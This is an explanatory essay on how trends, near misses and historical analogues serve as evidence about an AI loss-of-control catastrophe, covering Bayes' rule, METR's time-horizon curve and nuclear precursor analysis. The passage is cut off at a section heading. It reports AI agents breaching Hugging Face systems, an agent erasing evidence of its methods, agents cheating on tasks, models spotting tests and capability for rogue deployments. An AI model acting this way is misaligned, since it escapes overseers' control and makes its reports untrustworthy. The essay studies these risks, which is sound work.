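# Trends, near misses and historical analogues as evidence about a catastrophe that has not happened

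## How can there be evidence about an event that has never happened?

Evidence about an unprecedented catastrophe is always indirect. A catastrophe is a harm so large or so irreversible that people cannot learn from it by trial and error, and several of those that worry experts have never happened. Loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence is now the most debated of these. The UN Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines it as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, restrain or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The Panel was writing about an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. People stopped the agents. The Panel did not predict that a severe loss of control would follow,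 but it also refused to treat its own uncertainty as a reason to think that AI systems will stay controllable.

Experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is, as one would expect when there are no cases to count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-commissioned review of the science, records that some experts find it implausible while others think it likely enough to matter, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Computer Weekly reported that the review, which came out before the Hugging Face breach, held that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control and that there was too little evidence to determine when or how they might.

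People who try to judge the risk anyway rely on three kinds of evidence. Trends are changes in a measured quantity over time, such as the length of task that an AI system can complete, and forecasters extend them towards a level they consider dangerous. Near misses are events that could have become disasters but did not, because a safeguard held or someone was lucky; the Hugging Face breach is an obvious candidate. Analogues are past events or processes, such as the invention of nuclear weapons, that people use to reason about AI because they think the two are alike in some important way. Each can serve as an indicator, which is an observable fact whose probability depends on whether a catastrophe is coming.

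### Why nobody can score the indicator

A proposed indicator of an ordinary disaster can be tested against past events. If someone thinks a certain wind pattern precedes violent gusts, they can check past measurements and count how often it did. Hallerberg, Altmann and colleagues did this in *Precursors of extreme increments* for sudden jumps in wind speed and in artificial data, including a simulated series of ten million points. They compared the share of jumps that the warning sign preceded with the share of uneventful moments at which it appeared. A useful sign has a high first rate and a low second one. If the two rates are equal, the sign does no better than random guessing.

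The method requires a record with enough extreme events to support statistics about them, as Hallerberg and colleagues state. Meteorologists and seismologists both have such records. Even so, *Extreme Events* (Farazmand and Sapsis, 2018), a review of how such events arise and how to predict them, lists earthquakes among the phenomena that still lack reliable predictive models. But because earthquakes keep happening, seismologists can discover when an indicator is bad.

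An indicator of AI loss of control cannot be exposed as unreliable in this way, at least not in time. Its hit rate is undefined because there have been no events to predict. Its false-alarm rate is slightly easier to estimate, since the catastrophe has not happened in any year so far and observers can count how often the supposed sign appeared anyway. That count is provisional, because a sign that appeared in 2026 with nothing after it may be a false alarm, or the event it warned of may not have happened yet.

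Hallerberg and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing a warning sign. One is to start from disasters and find what usually came just before them. The other is to start from possible signs and find which one gives the highest chance that a disaster follows. The first method did worse, because what usually precedes a disaster may also be common at other times. This matters when searching history for warning signs. Commercial rivalry, for example, preceded many industrial accidents, but it was also common when no accident followed.

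### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Without a track record, the two rates have to come from somewhere else: from theory, from partial data, or from judgement. Once somebody has supplied them, a theorem named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes fixes how far the sign should move a probability. The probability before seeing the sign is the prior and the probability afterwards is the posterior. Between them stands the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the sign is if the catastrophe is coming, divided by how probable it is if not. Written in odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

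posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the prior is 5%, which in odds is 1 to 19. Suppose also that a certain indicator would appear in 60% of the worlds that end in catastrophe and in 20% of the worlds that do not. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. Seeing the indicator therefore turns odds of 1 to 19 into odds of 3 to 19, a probability of 13.6%. Not seeing it has a likelihood ratio too, 40/80 or one half, and that takes the odds down to 1 to 38, or 2.6%. The same sum in whole numbers, for a thousand imagined worlds, looks like this:

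| | Indicator appears | Indicator does not appear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No catastrophe | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The indicator appears in 220 worlds, and catastrophe follows in 30 of them, or 13.6%. A reader told that the indicator precedes 60% of catastrophes could easily conclude that the chance of catastrophe is now about 60%, but that ignores the 190 worlds in the second row, where the indicator appears and no catastrophe follows. Whether 13.6% is enough to act on depends on how harmful a false alarm would be.

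The result depends mostly on the 20%, the share of safe worlds in which the indicator appears. If that share were only 5%, seeing the indicator would raise the probability from 5% to 39%. If it were 50%, the probability would rise only to 5.9%. So people who disagree about what an incident means often agree about what happened but disagree about how common such incidents would be in safe worlds. The UN Panel's default interpretation of the Hugging Face breach is that people neglected basic cybersecurity practice, which one would expect in safe and doomed worlds alike. Its graver concern is that current training methods can leave agents with goals that nobody gave them and a willingness to break safety rules on purpose and hide what they do. A breach with that cause would be much rarer in safe worlds, so the likelihood ratio would be higher.

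### A sign can alarm only if its absence would reassure

For any indicator, the average of the probabilities you could end up with, weighted by how likely each one is, equals the prior. In the example, before anyone looks, there is a 22% chance of ending at 13.6% and a 78% chance of ending at 2.6%. The weighted average is 5%, the same as the prior, because the two columns of the table add up to the same fifty catastrophes. This is called conservation of expected evidence. Someone who expects a test, on balance, to move their estimate in a particular direction should have moved it already.

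If seeing a sign would raise the probability of a catastrophe, not seeing it must lower that probability. Someone who would find a breach alarming is therefore inconsistent if they also find a quiet year alarming because the systems must be hiding something. Optimists can make the same mistake. If they treat a contained breach as proof that the safeguards work, they cannot also take comfort from a year with no breach, because that year did not provide the proof.

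The two movements need not be the same size. In the example, the probability rises by 8.6 points or falls by 2.4, and the fall is more likely. The imbalance is extreme when the sign is rare. If an indicator would appear in 2% of the catastrophic worlds and 0.1% of the others, and the prior is again 5%, its appearance would raise the probability to 51% and its absence would lower it to 4.9%. A person who would be terrified by an event but barely reacts when it fails to happen may therefore be consistent, provided the event was always unlikely, though they should still lower their estimate slightly.

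### What a clean record supports

The simplest evidence about an event that has never happened is its absence so far. Statisticians have two standard ways of turning this into a number. One example is a danger that has been present for 80 years without the event, which is roughly the time since nuclear weapons were last used in war, in 1945.

An older method, from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one imaginary year with the event and one without it to the real record, then takes the fraction of years that had the event. With no events in 80 years, that gives 1/82, or about 1.2% a year. The imaginary years represent the assumption that, before the record began, every yearly rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible. Under the same assumption, the chance of at least one event in the next ten years is 11%.

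The "rule of three" gives an upper bound on the yearly rate instead of a best estimate. The bound is the rate at which 80 years without the event would have only a 5% chance of occurring. If the yearly rate is p, that chance is (1 − p)^80, which falls to 5% when p is close to 3/80. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 3.75% a year. At that rate, the event would be more likely than not to happen within a generation, so 80 years without it cannot rule out a danger that large.

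Almost nothing can be concluded from a short record. If the relevant kind of AI agent has existed for about three years, Laplace's method gives a probability of one in five per year, but nearly all of that figure comes from the two imaginary years the method adds to the record. The exact 95% upper bound is 63% per year. Both figures are correct, but neither would change the mind of someone who already has a view.

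A longer record would not cure the deeper trouble. Both methods assume that the hazard, the chance of the event in a given year if it has not happened yet, is the same every year. That is tolerable for meteorite strikes. For a technology that changes quickly it is false, because the early years tested something else. Suppose the hazard had doubled every year for 80 years. Then nearly all the danger in the record lies in the last few years, and the clean record excludes, at the same 95% confidence, only a hazard above about 86% in the final year. The other seven decades contribute next to nothing. Real hazards need not double annually, but the example shows how quickly a reassuring history can lose its force once the thing producing the history keeps changing. The UN Panel makes the same point about AI in words: stopping the agents in 2026 is no assurance about agents that are more capable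 and harder to monitor. (Both methods also take for granted that someone would have been left to record a failure, which for the very largest catastrophes is not obvious.)

### Estimating the steps instead of the event

A better approach comes from the study of American elections. In *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998) asked how likely it is that one person's vote decides a presidential election. No single vote ever has, and fifty-odd elections are too few to estimate the probability by counting. Most earlier researchers had relied on theory alone, often using models in which voters behave like tossed coins. That assumption greatly understates how much results vary. In a state with 160,000 voters, it implies variation of about an eighth of a percentage point, whereas actual state forecasts miss by around three points.

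Gelman and colleagues split the event of one vote deciding a presidential election into two steps. First, the voter's own state must be tied without that vote, or one vote short of a tie. Second, that state must decide the result in the electoral college, the body of 538 delegates that formally chooses the president. The probability of a decisive vote is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of the second given the first.

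The chance of an exact tie in an election can be estimated from elections that were not tied. A forecasting model fitted to the elections from 1948 to 1988 produces a bell curve of likely vote shares for each state, and the chance of a tie is the height of that curve at 50% divided by the number of voters. The national popular vote is a simpler example. For 1992, the forecast centred on 51.5% for the Democrats, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points and a forecast turnout of about 92 million. Dividing the height of the curve at 50% by 92 million gives a chance of roughly 1 in 13 million.

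The second step is to estimate the chance that a state's electoral votes would decide the election if that state were tied, which is easy to get wrong. Utah was strongly Republican, so if it were tied, the Democrats would almost certainly be winning in a landslide elsewhere and Utah's electoral votes would make no difference. To account for this, Gelman and colleagues added a pretend observation to the data, a tie in the state in question, and reran the whole model to predict the other 49 states. They estimated that the chance of one vote deciding the 1992 election was about 1 in 10 million in a typical state, 1 in 3.5 million in Vermont, and much lower than average in Utah and Nebraska. For the landslides of 1964, 1972 and 1984, the chance fell to one in hundreds of millions. The researchers were more confident that the chance was lower in those years than they were in the exact figures,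 which depend on the far tail of the model.

They could also check the approach against events that had come close. Of the 20,597 House elections between 1900 and 1992, 6 were decided by fewer than 10 votes, 49 by fewer than 100, and 585 by fewer than 1,000. That is about half an election for each vote of margin, so the chance that one vote decides a randomly chosen House race is about 1 in 41,000. A similarly rough estimate for the presidency, based on how often states finish within two points of a tie and how often the electoral college is close, gives 1 in 25 million for a voter in a medium-sized state, in line with the model's average over all the years. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) applied the approach a week before the 2008 election and got 1 in 60 million for the average voter.

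An event that has never happened may consist of steps that have happened many times. Engineers rely on this when they study accident precursors, which are events that complete part of a known path to an accident. For AI, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Panel, names three conditions that could together lead to a loss of control. The system has a goal that its developers did not intend, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its environment allows it to do so. Researchers can collect data on each condition by testing how often models pursue goals that nobody gave them, measuring what the models can do, and probing the defences around them.

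The analogy with elections has limits, though. Electoral law defines the only path to a decisive vote, so the two steps cover every case. Loss of control has no such defined path, and multiplying probabilities along one path leaves out every path that nobody thought of. The Utah problem is also worse here, because the Panel expects more capable agents to be better at finding loopholes. Capability therefore changes the chance that the environment fails, and multiplying separate estimates would understate the risk. The last step, from a breach that people stopped to one that they could not, also has no equivalent of the 49 House races decided by under a hundred votes. Breaking the problem into steps is still useful because it replaces one guess about everything with several measurements and a smaller guess, and shows where that guess is.

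### Extrapolating from smaller events

Some researchers extrapolate from smaller events to larger ones instead. In *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked whether the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, were an outlier. The next largest attack was about one-sixth as deadly. They took a database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, removed September 11, and fitted curves to the larger of the remaining attacks to see how fast frequency falls as the death toll rises. Extended to 3,000 deaths, the curves gave a chance of between 11% and 35% that at least one attack of that size would occur during that period. The smaller attacks alone were therefore evidence that such an event was not wildly improbable.

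That range is wide because several differently shaped curves fitted the smaller attacks about equally well but gave different estimates for the largest ones, where there was almost no data to choose between them. The method also treats all terrorism as the output of a single process, an assumption that Clauset and Woodard themselves call uncommon. It would be a bold assumption for AI, where there is no catalogue of thirteen thousand comparable incidents and the worst case may not be a bigger version of the small ones. The UN Panel leaves open whether today's safeguards will still work once agents can understand them and plan around them. If they do not, the large events would come from a different process from the small ones, and a curve fitted to the small ones could not be used to estimate the probability of the large ones.

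### Learning from samples of one or fewer

Sometimes there are hardly any events of any size. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two strategies organisations use in that situation. One is to examine the rare event in more detail and from more points of view, and to draw several interpretations from it instead of treating it as a single data point. The other is to simulate experience by working through near misses and hypothetical histories. *Experiencing the Improbable* (Lampel, Shamsie and Shapira, 2009) sets out two views of rare events. In one, a rare event is a probability to estimate, usually from how often such events occur. In the other, it is a unique event for people to make sense of.

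People studying AI use both of the strategies that March and colleagues describe. The Panel's brief examines the mechanisms behind one incident and compares them with wider research on how AI agents go wrong. Laboratory tests that give a model the chance to misbehave in an invented situation are simulated experience and, as with other simulations, the model may behave differently in the real situation. Bengio stressed this difference when he said that in 2026 the three conditions came together in a real system and not in a laboratory.

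A single occurrence is enough to refute the claim that a step is impossible, but it is weak evidence of how often the step will occur. March and colleagues warn that an organisation needs its members both to agree on what an event meant and to be right about it, and that the methods that produce agreement do not reliably produce truth. A popular but wrong interpretation of a single breach can last for years, whereas data from a thousand storms would eventually contradict a wrong interpretation of storms.

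## What do curves of AI progress say about catastrophic risk?

Researchers have measured what AI systems can do much more closely than any other step on the possible path to a loss of control. The best-known result is a progress curve, a graph of a measured ability against time, published by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for potentially dangerous abilities. The curve shows a steep rise in the length of task that leading systems can complete. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, an essay critical of the measure.

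METR measures one kind of AI ability on one kind of task, and a catastrophe would require more than ability. Many people still take the steepness of the curve as a sign of approaching danger.

### How METR draws the curve

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks as quickly as they can, and times them. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four counts as two hours long. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its results, the tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human times and uses estimates.

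Next, METR gives the tasks to an AI agent, a model with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The agent makes six independent attempts at each task. Staff check for reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) and rescore the attempts where they find it.

Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the models of the time succeeded almost always on tasks that took people less than four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks that took more than about four hours. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve to this decline:

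P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. METR plots each model's h against its release date, on a vertical scale where each equal step is a doubling. A straight line on that scale is exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

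A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with this horizon can also be more reliable on some two-hour tasks than on others, rather than having an even chance at each. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

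The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. If β were 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about 5 hours at 80% and about 8 minutes at 99%. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The right threshold depends on the danger. It is lower for an agent that can try repeatedly to break into a system, because one success is enough, than for an agent that has to stay hidden for a month and avoid every mistake that would expose it.

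### From seven months to under four

When METR published the measure in March 2025, it found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. It also saw signs that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The best model in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the AI company Anthropic, had a horizon of 59 minutes.

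In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from 59 minutes, it would have been only about 7 hours by then.

The horizon a year later depends on which rate continues:

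- At 3.6 months per doubling, a year contains 3.3 doublings, and 27 hours becomes about 270.
- At seven months per doubling, a year contains 1.7 doublings, and 27 hours becomes about 90.

In 40-hour weeks, that is nearly seven weeks of work compared with a little over two. After two years the figures are about 2,700 hours and 290 hours. The two rates differ less in when the horizon would reach a given length. It would reach a full working month, about 167 hours, in a little over nine months at the fast rate and about eighteen months at the slow one.

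For the same reason, errors in the level of the curve matter less than they seem to. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, which is about four months of progress at the fast rate. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected, because multiplying all the human times by the same number shifts the whole line without changing its slope. The slope could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

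### Will the fast rate last?

Changing the tasks can change the curve even if the models stay the same. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models already on the graph, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. The long-run doubling time was 196 days (about six and a half months), so the long-run trend did not result from the original choice of tasks.

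The bigger problem is that models become too capable for the tests to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Once a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate its 50% point, so the estimate depends on how the analyst draws the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake whose correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. An error that inflates recent horizons more than older ones makes the trend look too steep. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

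The harder tasks of November 2026 helped with measurement, but they make comparisons with earlier figures less certain. Early that year, a METR researcher guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that agents would reach more than 100 hours by December on software tasks like METR's, if anyone could still measure it. The published figure of 27 hours may mean that progress was slower than the researcher guessed. It may also mean that the new tasks are harder for AI than older tasks that take humans the same amount of time.

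Limited budgets could also slow the curve. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. While reinforcement learning used a small share of a company's computing power, the company could multiply that share without a larger total budget. Once the share is large, the computing power for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the budget does. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, used this argument to predict that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year towards the threefold seen before 2024. The slowdown had not shown up by November, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

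### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The main reason to expect even faster progress is that AI now does some of the research that improves AI. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much this mattered. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The public evidence is mostly an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5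 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the estimate fell to 1.4.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year. Outsiders cannot fully check any of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

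The time-horizon curve shows less acceleration than this. If the doubling time was already about four months in 2024, and progress then became twice as fast, it should have dropped to about two months. Kinniment and colleagues found 3.6 months. However, the index does not measure time horizons, and the November curve covers only public models. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the second difference matters. Someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, with the release of Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. He writes that this reading no longer fits once the unreleased models are included. Another hint of acceleration comes from METR's *Novedades*, the Spanish version of its news page, which notes that the errors OpenAI's models make in predicting text during early training have fallen several times faster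 since early 2026 than in 2022–2025.

Even a modest feedback effect would greatly change an extrapolation. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months. The horizon would reach about 390 hours after one year instead of 270, and about 37,000 after two, which is more than eighteen years of human work. At three years, the formula gives an infinite horizon. No real system does that, so something would have to slow the growth first, but the formula doesn't show what or when. METR compared an exponential with a curve of this type, using models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. Those data end before most of the acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic.

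### Objections to the graph

Some critics doubt that the data can support the conclusions people draw from them. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes people for basing large conclusions about AI timelines on just 14 samples. It also shows that the fitted curve can behave oddly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because its failure on every task in the two-to-four-hour range pulled the whole curve down. METR has since added longer tasks twice, which partly answers the complaint about sample size. The reanalysis by ErnestScribbler suggests that there is more reason to doubt the individual horizons than the doubling time.

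Other objections concern the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small improvement that takes a model across this range looks like a large one. This may distort the older part of the graph, but the leading models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so it does not explain the fast growth since then.

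Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. To say that AI is improving exponentially, one needs a scale on which each extra unit is the same amount of "better", as each degree Celsius is the same amount of "hotter", and no such scale exists for AI ability. The time horizon grows exponentially and its logarithm grows linearly, but the data don't show which is the better measure of ability. This matters less for judging danger, which depends on when a system becomes able to do a particular harmful thing, because that date is the same whichever scale is used.

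The most practically important objection is that the tasks are unlike real work. METR concedes much of this. Its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and agents do worse on messier ones. The human times come from people new to the material, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours, and it might take someone who knows the project much less. METR's *Investigación*, a list of its studies in Spanish, includes two findings that support the objection. AI agents often write code that passes automatic tests but is not ready to use, because of problems such as poor test coverage. And in a randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19% longer when they used AI tools.

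Those tools are old now, and the more recent evidence is mixed. According to the same list, agents had completed some weeks-long coding tasks by April 2026, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. The models did much worse when METR tested their judgement in November. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR's main curve uses tasks whose answers a program can check, as in coding and mathematics, and companies can easily apply reinforcement learning to such tasks.

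Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between projections based on METR's curve and figures from OpenAI and Google on the work that AI does inside those companies. For September 2026, the projection gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, ratios that imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's internal figure had grown much more slowly since June than the projections.

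Part of that gap comes from the projection. The 26.7 hours was converted from another index, and METR's own 27 hours is for 50% success. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% one, as in the earlier illustration, METR's measurement implies an 80% horizon about 27 times OpenAI's internal figure, rather than 133 times. Some of the remaining gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, an objection that Naam lists himself. If more than a fifth of requests are impossible, no system can reach 80% success, however short the tasks. A large gap probably remains after both adjustments.

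The rate of improvement seems to carry over between kinds of task better than the time horizon itself does. METR found rates broadly similar to its original seven-month doubling on nine other benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving, but the horizons were very different. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's method to a separate set of machine-learning tasks, found a doubling time of 4.8 months and a horizon of 14.5 hours for GPT-5, more than six times METR's figure. The slope of METR's curve is therefore decent evidence of how fast AI is improving at checkable technical work in general, but the 27-hour horizon is a poor guide to what a model can do in any other setting.

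### From a test score to a catastrophe

A long time horizon is several steps away from a catastrophe. The table lists the links and what METR's curve contributes to each.

| Link | Question | What the curve contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | Can the system complete long tasks in a test? | Measures it directly |
| Real-world ability | Can it do similar work outside the test? | The rate of change, but hardly the level |
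| Dangerous ability | Can it do what serious harm would require, such as breaking into computers or evading pursuit? | Some evidence, as the tasks include cybersecurity |
| Opportunity | Does it have the access and permissions? | Nothing |
| Harmful behaviour | Would it act against what people want? | Nothing |
| Failed safeguards | Would people fail to notice or stop it? | A little, since abler agents may be harder to catch |

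Naam's gap is in the second link. How reassuring it is depends on whether harmful tasks are more like office work or test questions. Breaking into a computer system resembles a test question in that the attacker can tell at once whether an attempt has worked, so an agent may be better at it than its performance in an ordinary job suggests. Keeping that access for months while defenders try to remove the attacker is messier, and so more like office work.

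Evidence that AI progress is speeding up does little to settle how high the catastrophic risk is. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and in the same period it reviewed the company's August assessment of the risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but adds that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

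### Measuring what AI systems do with their abilities

Evidence about the later links has to come from watching how systems behave. METR attempted this from mid-February to mid-March 2026, in a pilot study of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents the results. The companies let METR test internal models and read the reasoning that the models write out before they act. They could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

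METR studied the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without people's knowledge or permission. It organised its findings under means (the harmful actions an agent could take), motive (why it might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed). The main conclusion of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. METR did not think they could have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected shutting one down to get harder in the following months unless the companies improved their models' alignment and their own security and monitoring.

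Vermes, in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, describes two of the incidents. OpenAI had told an internal agent to use a particular piece of software, but the agent did the task another way and added code that erased the evidence. An Anthropic agent cheated on an assignment despite instructions not to. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a machine-made summary of the study, counts 44 such incidents and reports that 16% of the successes on hard tasks involved cheating.

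These observations are evidence about whether capable systems do what people want, which time horizons don't measure. An agent that hides its methods is less likely to appear, though still possible, if training reliably gives models the goals their developers intended. Training that rewards high scores will produce some cheating, and an agent can cheat on a test without having any further goal. The examples are stronger evidence that current training has flaws than that those flaws would lead to disaster in a more capable system.

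Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model may behave well only because it knows its honesty is being tested. METR's *Notas de investigación*, a list of its short research notes, describes a comparison by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor of 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell which kind of test they were facing, often because the situation looked fake.

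### Would the curve look different if AI were safe?

People who think powerful AI would escape control expect its abilities to grow quickly, and so do many people who think it will be as manageable as other technologies. Companies are spending heavily to improve it whichever group is right. A curve showing rapid progress therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two views, and should barely change anyone's confidence in either.

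It does count against a third view, that we are safe because progress will stall. Suppose someone starts out undecided among these views, with the invented numbers below.

| View | Before | Chance of a steep curve | After seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will stall before it is dangerous | 40% | 20% | 14% |
| AI will become powerful and stay controllable | 40% | 80% | 57% |
| AI will become powerful and escape control | 20% | 80% | 29% |

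The probability of danger rises from 20% to 29% only because the view that AI will stall becomes less likely. The odds between the other two views stay at two to one against danger. More evidence of the same kind could therefore raise the probability of danger to at most 33%, even if it ruled out a stall completely. Someone who had already ruled out a stall would not change their estimate.

Evidence about how AI behaves can change the other ratio, between the two views about powerful AI. Suppose the incidents in METR's risk report were twice as likely if AI is going to escape control as under either of the other views. Adding them would make the two views about powerful AI equally probable, at 44% each. Extending the time-horizon curve will not show whether "twice as likely" is right.

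The curve is more useful for estimating when the danger would arrive, if there is one. Someone who believed that agents become dangerous once they can do a month's work unaided could use it to predict that they will reach that point in nine to eighteen months, or sooner if AI research keeps accelerating. Nobody knows whether a month is the right threshold, and judging by Naam's figures, an agent that can do month-long METR tasks may manage only much shorter ones in practice.

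Timing also affects the size of the risk, because safeguards take time to build. Over the two years a defence might take to develop, agents' horizons would grow about tenfold at the slow rate and about a hundredfold at the fast rate.

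## Does a near miss show that the danger is high or that the safeguards work?

A near miss provides information about safeguards that a curve of AI progress almost entirely lacks. But people can draw opposite conclusions from the same event, because some look at how close the disaster came and others at the defence that held. Nuclear engineers have long experience of estimating probabilities from such events, because their reactors have produced thousands of reports of minor failures and very few damaged cores.

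### How engineers score a near miss at a reactor

In 1978, a review group advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to make more use of what had happened at power plants when estimating their risks. The NRC set up a programme to do this in the summer of 1979, according to Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004). A few months earlier, part of a reactor core had melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

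The programme uses accident precursor analysis, which starts from a risk model of the plant. The model takes an initial fault, such as the loss of outside electricity, and branches at each safety system that then has to work. Each branch has a failure probability based on tests and past breakdowns of pumps, valves and generators, and some paths end in core damage. To score a real event, analysts find the matching path, set the failure probability of whatever failed to 1, leave the other probabilities unchanged, and recalculate. The result is the conditional probability of core damage, which *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2021) describes as the remaining distance to the accident.

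Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power and one of its two emergency generators does not start. The other generator works, and nobody is hurt. If the second generator fails 5% of the time, and operators would then restore power too late to prevent core damage 20% of the time, the chance that an event like this damages the core is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 in 100.

Inspectors sometimes find broken equipment before it is needed. Analysts then estimate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted, so a generator broken for three months scores higher than one broken for a day. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the usual threshold for a precursor at an increase of one in a million, and the threshold for a "significant" precursor at one in a thousand.

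Adding the scores and dividing by the years of reactor operation gives an accident rate for the whole industry. Suppose a group of reactors runs for 500 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year is one reactor-year) and has one precursor scored at 0.1 and ten at 0.01. The scores add up to 0.2, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0004 per reactor-year, or one severe accident in 2,500 reactor-years, whereas counting actual accidents would have given a rate of zero.

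### The first study and the argument over it

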